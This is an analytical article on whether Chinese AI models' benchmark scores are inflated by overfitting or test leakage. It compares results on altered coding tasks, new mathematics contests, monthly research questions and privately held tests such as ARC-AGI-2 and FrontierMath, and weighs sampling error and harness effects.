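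Such repairs are common even in benchmarks that developers rely on. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that needed changes for version 2.1. The faults were in the instructions, the computing environment, the reference solutions, the tests or the time and memory limits. Fresh tests are more likely than old ones to contain such faults because fewer people have had time to find them.

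### Kimi K3 and the loss of freshness

Moonshot's scores on DeepSWE rose quickly after the benchmark's launch. Kimi K2.6 scored 24% on the first version, and Kimi K2.7 Code scored 31% on the repaired version in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about seven weeks after DeepSWE appeared. Its model card, as reproduced by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists scores of 67.5% with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% with mini-SWE-agent, so the choice of harness explains almost none of the rise. K3 was level with GPT-5.5, which scored 67% on the repaired version.

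A jump of this size can be real progress. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 points higher than Opus 4.6 in Datacurve's first set of results, and neither model could have trained on the published tasks. K3 was also much more ambitious than an ordinary update. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the first open-weight model of its size class, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

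But K3 came out after DeepSWE was public. Anyone can download the tasks and graders and, since June, read every recorded attempt behind the v1.1 leaderboard. Seven weeks is short for general training but may be long enough to add material to the later stages. Developers also had a reason to prepare for the test. Shi reports that leading AI companies had adopted it and that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had added it to its index of coding agents.

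Developers could have tuned their models for DeepSWE without using the published tasks. Datacurve mainly sells training data, and it built DeepSWE partly to find out whether such data improve models. A model trained on long programming tasks written in a similar way, whether its developer bought them or made them, would probably do better on DeepSWE. Some of that improvement would carry over to other long tasks.

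Other Chinese developers' scores also rose quickly. In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 44%, compared with 18% for GLM-5.1 a few weeks earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved only 8% of the full DeepSWE set in May, but by November V4.1 Flash, from the company's line of smaller models, scored 76% on a subset of 89 tasks. An evaluator can't tell from these scores alone whether the models became better at programming or more familiar with the test, and would need tasks the models have not seen to find out.

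### MaxxBench, an altered version of DeepSWE

To make MaxxBench, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and graders to match. One change requires filenames in lowercase. An agent that has learned the original solution will fail if it reproduces that solution unchanged.

For the replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the GAIR team ran the original and altered tasks in the same harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

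| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop | Fall in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | by a factor of 1.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | by a factor of 2.4 |

A differential drop can't be calculated from either drop, because the replication includes no US model. According to the GAIR team, Lo and Lo found that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores, but a search for the original article turned up no scores for US models. Those scores could change the conclusion. If a US model that scored 84% on the original tasks also fell to 68%, its D against K3.1 Pro would be zero. If it fell only to 80%, D would be 12 points.

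The GAIR team gives no margins of error. If the two versions were independent samples of 89 tasks, each drop would have a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The true error is probably smaller, because the altered tasks correspond to the originals and each model made several attempts. So the drops are probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them is too small to show that K3.1 Pro is more overfitted than V4.1 Flash.

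The alterations may also have made the tasks harder. An agent has to satisfy every requirement to pass, so an extra one can only lower its chances. K3.1 Pro succeeded on the altered tasks 81% as often as on the originals, and V4.1 Flash 82% as often. If the changes caused a new mistake in 18% to 19% of the attempts that would otherwise have passed, they would explain both drops without any overfitting.

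Capable agents often overlook requirements, even in tasks they have never seen, so an agent might miss a requirement as easy as lowercase filenames. Shi reports that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in about two-thirds of the attempts his team examined, while GPT models were the least likely to do so. A lower score on MaxxBench could therefore result from overlooked instructions as well as from reliance on a remembered solution. Overlooked instructions might lower Claude's score more than a Chinese model's, and lower GPT's score less.

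It would help to repeat the check that Zhang and colleagues made with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, this time using GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. These models came out before DeepSWE or at about the same time, so they are unlikely to have trained on its tasks. If they also lose about a fifth of their successes on the altered versions, the alterations have made the tasks harder. If they lose almost nothing, the newer models' drops are much stronger evidence of overfitting. The older models would also provide a US comparison, although the weaker ones solve too few of the original tasks to give a precise result.

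Even on the altered tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 68%, compared with 24% for K2.6 on the full set of original tasks six months earlier. The alterations removed about 16 points of a 60-point rise, so much of Moonshot's improvement is probably real. But 68% may still be too high, because an altered task keeps the same project and most of the same solution, which would help a model that had trained on the original.

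## Recent contest problems and regularly refreshed tests

Contest organizers write new problems each year and publish them on a known date, so a contest is a fresh test for any model whose training data end before that date. The problems are entirely new, whereas an altered benchmark task still contains most of the original.

To look for overfitting, an evaluator runs the same models on the new contest and on the previous year's, which has been online for a year and serves as the public test. The new contest may be harder, because its problems aren't matched one by one to the old ones, as GSM1k's were. D accounts for this difference in difficulty by subtracting the US models' drop. It may not account for a change of topic, for instance if the new contest has more combinatorics and Chinese models are weaker at it.

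Developers often don't publish their models' training data cutoffs, so evaluators usually go by release dates. A model released before a contest certainly hasn't trained on its problems, but one released a few months later may have.

### The shrinkage gap between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Many of these comparisons use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The exam has two versions each year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy.

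An analysis from late 2025 compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions for 7 Chinese and 12 Western models, mainly using data from Artificial Analysis. It called the difference between the two groups the "shrinkage gap". The table lists the models by 2024 score so that those with similar public scores are close together.

| Model | Country | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | 94.3 | 92.7 | 1.6 |
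| o4-mini (high) | US | 94.0 | 90.7 | 3.3 |
| o3 | US | 90.3 | 88.3 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | China | 89.3 | 76.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 88.7 | 87.7 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax-M1 80k | China | 84.7 | 61.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | 84.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 82.3 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | US | 75.7 | 73.3 | 2.4 |
| o1 | US | 74.4 | 71.5 | 2.9 |
| Magistral Medium | France | 73.6 | 64.9 | 8.7 |
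| Kimi K2-Instruct | China | 69.6 | 49.5 | 20.1 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 69.3 | 57.0 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 61.3 | 56.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | China | 52.0 | 41.0 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 43.7 | 34.7 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 39.2 | 26.0 | 13.2 |
| Nova Premier | US | 17.0 | 17.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | US | 15.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The Chinese models lost 13.7 points on average and the Western models lost 4.5, so D is about 9 points. These losses were 21% and 10% of their 2024 scores, respectively. The p-value was 0.09, so a difference this large would appear about 9% of the time if the two groups did not differ. A harder contest in 2025 is unlikely to explain the losses, since human contestants did about 4% better than in 2024.

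The gap between Chinese and US models is less consistent when comparing models with similar public scores. DeepSeek R1 0528 lost 12 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MiniMax-M1 lost 15 more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Qwen3 lost 7 points less than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V3 lost only 4 more than GPT-4.1. The two Kimi K2 rows appear to be two measurements of one model. Their 2024 scores are almost the same, but their drops differ by 8 points, nearly as much as the gap between the countries.

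The result also depends on who ran the tests. In scores from GAIR, the laboratory behind the leak search, the Chinese models lost 19.4% of their 2024 performance and the Western models 15.6%. In scores from the evaluation company Vals AI, the losses were 11.2% and 10.8%, and excluding Meta's models widened that gap only to about 2 percentage points. The analysis attributes the smaller gaps to the many weak models in those two sets. Keeping only the top models in the Artificial Analysis data reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 9. The finding is still fragile, because the gap nearly disappears in one of the three data sets.

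Only three of the 19 models came out before the AIME 2025 exams: DeepSeek V3 (down 13.2 points), o1 (down 2.9) and the November version of GPT-4o (down 9.0). Some of the other 16 may have trained on the exam problems, which would make their measured drops too small. The analysis concludes that several Chinese models generalized less well on this contest, for reasons that can't be determined from the scores. It doesn't treat the gap as proof of leakage.

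### Using human results to allow for difficulty

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on new mathematics contests soon after the problems appear. The project's paper, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), corrects for difficulty using human results instead of US models' results. It matches the 2024 and 2025 scores of contestants at the same percentile, then checks whether each model's two scores fit that relationship.

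Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores would predict. The gap was about 40 points for Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B, which came out in November 2024, before AIME 2025 took place. It was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less famous contest. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT problems are less likely to be in training data.

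The worst case was therefore Chinese, but the researchers consider AIME 2024 contaminated for most leading models.

New contests can also contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. These were mostly easy problems that strong models would solve anyway. They could still hide part of a drop in score between older and newer tests, because a model that has memorized an earlier version of a problem would score higher on the new contest too.

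Model scores seem to depend on how well known a contest is, even among contests from the same year. The table compares scores on AIME 2025 with scores on CMIMC 2025, a less prominent 40-problem contest from Carnegie Mellon University. MathArena ran every model itself.

| Model | Country | AIME 2025 | CMIMC 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 95.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| GLM 4.5 | China | 93.3 | 71.3 | 22.0 |
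| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | China | 91.7 | 75.6 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | US | 90.8 | 83.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT OSS 120B | US | 90.0 | 85.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 87.5 | 58.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 84.2 | 66.9 | 17.3 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | China | 83.3 | 70.6 | 12.7 |

GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek dropped far more from AIME to CMIMC than the US models with similar AIME scores, but a Google model dropped the most. Across all 12 models listed on MathArena, the three Chinese models dropped 17 points on average and the nine US models dropped 11. Nearly all 12 were released after both contests, so neither test is strictly fresh. CMIMC may also be harder than AIME.

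### Sampling error with 30 problems

A contest is a small sample of the problems its organizers might have written. If a model would solve a share p of all such problems, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 30, the standard error of a score is √(0.09 / 30) = 0.055, or 5.5 points. One problem is worth 3.3 points. If two models both have a true rate of 90% and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.7 points. D uses four scores, which raises the standard error to 11 points. For DeepSeek R1 0528 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, D was 12.3 points, with a standard error of up to 12.7.

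The errors are not fully independent, because both models attempt the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Comparing the models problem by problem takes this into account. Suppose each model attempts each problem once, and the US model solves three that the Chinese model misses, while the Chinese model solves none that the US model misses. The gap is 10 points, but if two equally good models disagreed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. That chance falls below 5% only when there are six such problems, which is a gap of 20 points.

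Repeated attempts reduce the error less than MathArena's calculation implies. MathArena tests each model four times on each of the 30 problems and treats the 120 answers as independent trials, which halves the standard error to 2.7 points. But a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. The extra attempts average out variation between runs, but not the luck of which problems the organizers chose. Adding more models doesn't remove that luck either, because all 19 models in the shrinkage analysis were tested on the same two editions. A few problems that happened to suit US models could have shifted the whole comparison.

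### Contests in 2026

Chinese and US models scored almost the same on AIME 2026. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I* lists results for the first of that year's two exams, and its *Reasoning on HMMT Feb. 2025* lists results for the same six models on an older contest.

| Model | Country | HMMT February 2025 | AIME 2026, first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 92.9 | 93.3 |
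| GLM-4.7 | China | 97.1 | 92.9 |
| GLM-5 | China | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 97.3 | 90.6 |

All of these models except GLM-5 came out before AIME 2026. From the older contest to the newer one, the Chinese models lost 3.0 points on average and the US models lost 3.2, so D is about zero. Three of the models can also be compared across two AIME editions, using the 2025 scores in Wizwand's *Reasoning Score on AIME 2025*. From AIME 2025 to AIME 2026, Gemini 3 Pro lost 4.4 points, Kimi K2.5 lost 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 0.4.

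These results are weak evidence against the overfitting claim. The AIME 2026 figures appear to come from a table published by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5. With 15 problems, a score of 93% has a standard error of 6.6 points. All 12 results on LLM Stats' *AIME 2026* page are also self-reported by developers, including the top score of 96.4% for Kimi K2.6.

Independent evaluators soon stopped using these contests to compare leading models. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) lists a best score of 98.1% in April and calls the benchmark saturated. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 in MathArena's own runs. When scores are near 100%, a stronger model has little room to show its lead. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't help much, because the difference between 97% and 93% on a 30-problem contest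 is a single problem.

Olympiads that require written proofs left models more room to improve, at least for a while. MathArena ran models on the six problems of the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A jury of three US models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution.

| Model | Country | Short-answer contests | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 92.3 | 98.2 |
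| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | China | 66.1 | 44.6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 had similar scores on short-answer contests, but on the olympiad's proofs V4 Pro scored 14 points higher than Opus 4.6 and 35 points lower than GPT-5.4. V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 came out in April, after the olympiad, so its problems may not have been new to them. The problems were new to Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun that came out in February, and it scored close to Opus 4.6. Dekoninck and colleagues warn against ranking models by proof contests of this size, since each of the six problems is worth 17 points.

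Even a contest with new problems is a weak test of general ability. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of contest problems, and that training raises scores on later contests because their problems have the same style. A Chinese model that is very good at contest mathematics can match a US model on AIME 2026 without any leakage and still trail it in other kinds of work.

### New research questions every month

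MathArena has moved from contests to recent research. For its ArXivMath test, an AI model turns new mathematics papers into questions with a single answer, and a person checks each question. The project makes a new edition every month and retires it after three months. It also makes BrokenArXiv, in which models lose marks for giving purported proofs of claims that recent papers have refuted. Since August 2026, models have run in coding harnesses with local software but no internet access.

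| Model | Country | ArXivMath, August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | US | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (17 October version) | China | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

The Chinese models are much further behind on the research questions than on AIME. That alone does not show overfitting, because the research questions are harder and require different knowledge.

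Comparing editions is more informative. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, when the August and September papers were already public but most of the October papers were too new to have been in its training data. From September to October, K3.1 Pro lost 18.5 points, while the three US models lost 2.7 on average. The difference between these drops, D, is about 16 points, and the gap between K3.1 Pro and the US models also widens in log-odds. Overfitting would produce this pattern.

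However, there are good reasons to doubt it. The September edition has 53 questions and the October one 47, so the standard error of K3.1 Pro's drop is about 10 points. On BrokenArXiv, K3.1 Pro lost 5.5 points over the same month, less than Gemini 4 Argon's 9.9. Moonshot would also have had only a few weeks to add September's papers to the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models' scores on editions from before and after their release are "almost always very consistent", which is evidence against widespread leakage.

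Outside evaluators can also underestimate Chinese models by running them badly. When MathArena limited models to 20 uses of a programming tool on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25%, compared with 50% when the limit was 200. Closed models gained less because they had stayed within the original limit. Z.ai's service once cut off long requests, which lowered GLM's scores on hard problems until MathArena changed its method.

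New questions don't prevent benchmark-targeted tuning either, since the format stays the same. The MathArena team used its benchmark procedure to make almost 6,000 training questions from older papers, then tuned a small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's answers. On questions it had not seen, Qwen3.5-2B gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. A developer could do the same on a larger scale.

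Across MathArena's research tests, K3.1 Pro has an estimated average of 54%, compared with 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It scores between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Dekoninck and colleagues put it four to six months behind the frontier. On a broader index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. The lag on MathArena's new questions is slightly shorter than the average lag on the index, whereas it should be clearly longer if overfitting hid a large part of the gap. However, one model's position in mathematics is not directly comparable with a three-year average.

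### LiveBench and the 6% gap

Similar tests exist for programming. SWE-rebench collects tasks from recent changes to public software projects, and LiveCodeBench Pro takes problems from recent programming contests. Because the tasks have dates, an evaluator can score a model separately on those from before and after its release, instead of mixing them in a single score.

LiveBench, which covers mathematics, programming, data analysis and other subjects, also adds new questions over time. It is the source of a widely reported estimate that Chinese models have almost caught up. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 3% after the release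 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Bloomberg Intelligence probably calculates the gap as the relative difference between each country's best overall LiveBench score. In October, V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of the higher score, which rounds to the published 3%. If the June gap of 6% was calculated the same way and the top score was around 80, it was about 5 points.

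Such a percentage doesn't show how long one country trails the other, because it depends on how widely a benchmark spreads out models' scores and tends to shrink as both countries' scores approach 100. A different ranking can also give a very different figure. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9%. A single release can also change the figure, because it compares only each country's best model.

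Neither TNW nor 观察者网 gives the share of LiveBench questions that were new to the models. That share determines how much overfitting the overall score could reveal. Suppose a sixth of the questions are new, and a Chinese model scores 12 points lower on them than on the old ones, while a US model scores the same on both. The weaker performance on new questions would lower the Chinese model's overall score by only 2 points. A small gap on LiveBench is therefore compatible with a substantial D, but it would also appear if Chinese models had simply improved.

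How far V4.1 Flash trails US models depends heavily on the test. On LiveBench, it was 2.3 points behind the best US model. On MathArena's September questions, its October version scored 45.3%, about half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91.5%. Overfitting need not explain the contrast, because the two tests differ in difficulty and subject. Separate LiveBench scores for old and new questions would be a better check, because the subject and format would be the same.

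## Private test sets run by independent evaluators

New test questions can end up in training data soon after they are published. Some evaluators never publish theirs, which should keep them out for good. As with fresh tests, a low score alone is not a sign of overfitting.

### How evaluators keep questions private

The ARC Prize Foundation, a US nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, has published detailed rules on who can access them. It divides the puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which is used for an annual competition. The official scores of commercial models come from a semi-private set. Its puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test a closed model.

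ARC Prize calls these puzzles "semi-private" because some may leak over time. It requires companies to agree not to keep any data, gives models no web search, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so overfitting should raise public scores first. If the gap later narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked too.

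Epoch AI takes similar care with FrontierMath, its mostly unpublished mathematics test. It lets outsiders read models' full answers for only ten public questions, and it blocks bots from the site that holds them.

Evaluators have more control when testing open-weight models, because any company can host one. They can choose a host that promises to keep no data, so the developer never receives the questions. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath. The evaluation group METR and the researcher behind a programming test called WeirdML do the same. However, a model may perform slightly worse on an outside host than on its developer's own service. ARC Prize uses the developer's service where one exists and another host otherwise.

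US companies therefore handle more private test questions than Chinese companies do. If some of those questions reached the training data, US scores would rise, and private tests would exaggerate the gap between the countries.

### ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids. The model must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, reports that the semi-private set consists of 120 puzzles made by people.

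In March 2026, Chinese models could solve very few of the puzzles. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 12%, Z.ai's GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored 5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 4%. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GLM-5 at 4.9%, the same score as two US models from the first half of 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's Grok 4 had scored about 16% in July 2025. By these scores, GLM-5 was eight months behind o3-pro, and K2.5 was more than six months behind Grok 4. These lags are rough, since a score of 5% is only about six puzzles.

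The same models had been much closer to Claude Opus 4.5 in contest mathematics, where GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored within a point of it on AIME 2026. Opus 4.5 solved more than 30% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and even for K2.5, the best of the three, D against Opus 4.5 is at least 17 points. But the two tests require very different skills, so a model could have achieved its AIME score without overfitting and still be poor at grid puzzles.

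Chinese scores rose steeply over the following months. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*, by each model's release date in 2026.

| Released | Model | Country | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | US | 92.5% |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | China | 60.4% |
| 16 July | Grok 4.5 | US | 52.6% |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | US | 60.4% |
| 31 July | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | China | 61.4% |
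| 13 August | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | China | 61.3% |
| 26 August | GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 65.8% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | US | 95.0% |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 72.9% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | US | 61.4% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | US | 61.3% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | China | 78.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | US | 95.8% |

(DeepSeek's V4 Pro had improved since its April release, for which CAISI measured 46% in its own run of the benchmark.)

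Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an official score of about 69%, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this test. The October version of V4.1 Flash reached 78% almost six months after the release of GPT-5.5, which scored 85%. The Chinese models still scored well below the best US models, but they matched or beat several others, including every Grok model in the table.

Comparisons between Chinese and US models that Artificial Analysis (2026) rates about equally give mixed results. The most closely matched pair is DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both score 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, and DeepSeek's model is one point ahead on ARC-AGI-2. Kimi K3 has about the same index score as GPT-5.5 but scores about 25 points lower on ARC-AGI-2. K3 also scores 7 points higher than V4 Flash 0731 on the index but does not score higher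 on ARC-AGI-2, so the two tests evidently measure different things even among Chinese models.

Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 46.0% at low reasoning effort and 61.4% at maximum effort. Kimi K3's scores range from 12.4% to 60.4%. A comparison that ran K3 at low effort would have placed it level with K2.5.

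### Kimi K3 on public and semi-private puzzles

Comparing a model's scores on ARC-AGI-2's public and semi-private puzzles is also a much cleaner check for memorization than comparing its ARC-AGI-2 and AIME scores, because the two sets of puzzles have the same format and nearly the same difficulty. A model that had memorized the public puzzles should do worse on the semi-private ones.

At maximum effort, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 68 of the 120 public puzzles listed on its ARC Prize page, or 57%, slightly below its semi-private score of 60.4%. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, it solved about 95% of the 400 public puzzles and scored 94.5% on the semi-private set, although ARC Prize considers those public puzzles easier than the semi-private ones.

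K3 therefore shows no sign of having overfitted ARC's public puzzles, but this check is not very sensitive. With 120 puzzles in each set, the difference between the two ARC-AGI-2 scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so a true drop of up to about 9 points would fit the data. The two scores may also have been calculated slightly differently. A score of 60.4% on 120 puzzles equals about 72.5 puzzles, which suggests partial credit for puzzles with more than one test grid, while a count of passes gives no partial credit.

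Nor can this check detect training on large numbers of similar puzzles, which would raise both scores together.

### Whether ARC puzzles measure a narrow skill

US developers had more reason than Chinese ones to train their models on ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that four US companies reported ARC scores when they launched models that year. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3, and the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 found no test of pure reasoning among them (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). If US companies trained for this kind of puzzle and Moonshot did not, K3's low ARC score would partly reflect Moonshot's priorities.

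There is some evidence that developers train models for specific benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2025* describes "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well on new puzzles because its training covered the domain thoroughly. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own number-to-color mapping while working on ARC puzzles, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Its training data almost certainly included a lot of ARC material. This is benchmark-targeted tuning by a US company, and keeping the test puzzles private does not prevent it.

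Such preparation can greatly raise the scores of specialized systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 set, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. The winning entries run offline. A system built for these puzzles can therefore beat every Chinese model in the table without being a better general model.

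Results on professional tasks also suggest that ARC-AGI-2 measures a narrow ability. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2% on it, 29 points more than Kimi K3. But in Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, a group of leaderboards for professional work, K3 scored slightly higher than Gemini in finance (5.5% against 4.5%), healthcare (4.0% against 2.0%) and a test of software engineers' judgment (12.2% against 10.6%). Gemini scored higher on spreadsheets (18.3% against 13.4%).

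ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, was meant to be harder to prepare for. It puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, while the October version of V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. That is about 94 points below GPT-6, but in time V4.1 Flash was a little over three months behind GPT-5.6, or more if an earlier US model had already passed 5.8%.

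The harness also matters here. ARC Prize tests some models with a plain interface and others with tools their developers designed to manage long conversations. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 needed such tools to score 100%. A Chinese model without comparable tools would be at a disadvantage unrelated to overfitting.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems, many at research level, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, which runs the models itself, reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier on this test. That matches the average lag on Epoch AI's general index, so it is no evidence that public benchmarks made the gap look much smaller than it was. However, FrontierMath is part of that index, so the two results are not independent.

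The contrast was sharper for Kimi K3 in July. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. In the same week, K3 ranked first for web design on Code Arena, where people vote for the result they prefer.

scaling01 turned several of K3's results into lags. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier. On a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

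Overfitting could explain the spread from about one month to more than seven, but so could the mix of subjects. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks contained no serious mathematics test. A developer that concentrated on agents and programming would get this pattern without memorizing anything. A better test of overfitting would compare K3's FrontierMath score with its score on public problems of similar difficulty, but few public problems are that hard.

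FrontierMath is also not fully private. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems before it announced o3, which set a record on the test. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

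Even if OpenAI kept to the agreement, it could have used the problems to decide what kind of mathematics to train for or which version of a model to release. Either use would have raised OpenAI's scores and, because no Chinese company had the same opportunity, lengthened the measured Chinese lag.

This access cannot explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's models also score close to 90% on the hardest tier, and Anthropic did not commission the questions. The access matters more for the seven-month comparison with GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. Scores on the 50 holdout questions alone would show whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems the company can see.

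### SimpleBench, WeirdML and METR's time horizons

Three smaller private tests gave long lags for Chinese models in 2025.

SimpleBench, from the team behind the YouTube channel AI Explained, consists of everyday reasoning questions with misleading details. Most people do better on them than AI models. DeepSeek R1 0528, released in May 2025, scored 40.8%, just below the 41.7% scored by OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released eight months earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.4%.

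These two models scored about the same on AIME 2024, but Gemini led by 12 points on AIME 2025 and by 22 on SimpleBench. The SimpleBench gap is weaker evidence of overfitting because its questions are about ordinary situations, which a model trained mainly on mathematics and programming might handle badly.

Håvard Tveit Ihle runs WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares open-weight and closed models on WeirdML. About four months after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek R1 matched some of its results on other benchmarks, but it did not catch up on WeirdML. The May 2025 version of R1 came closer. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it, so the Chinese models still had not caught up with o1-preview on WeirdML 11 months after its release.

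Overfitting may explain part of the longer lag on WeirdML, but delays of this length are not unique to Chinese developers. On the same test, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and the first to do so was a US model, Meta's Llama 3 405B. Open-weight developers generally had less computing power than the leading closed developers, and having less may hurt performance more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

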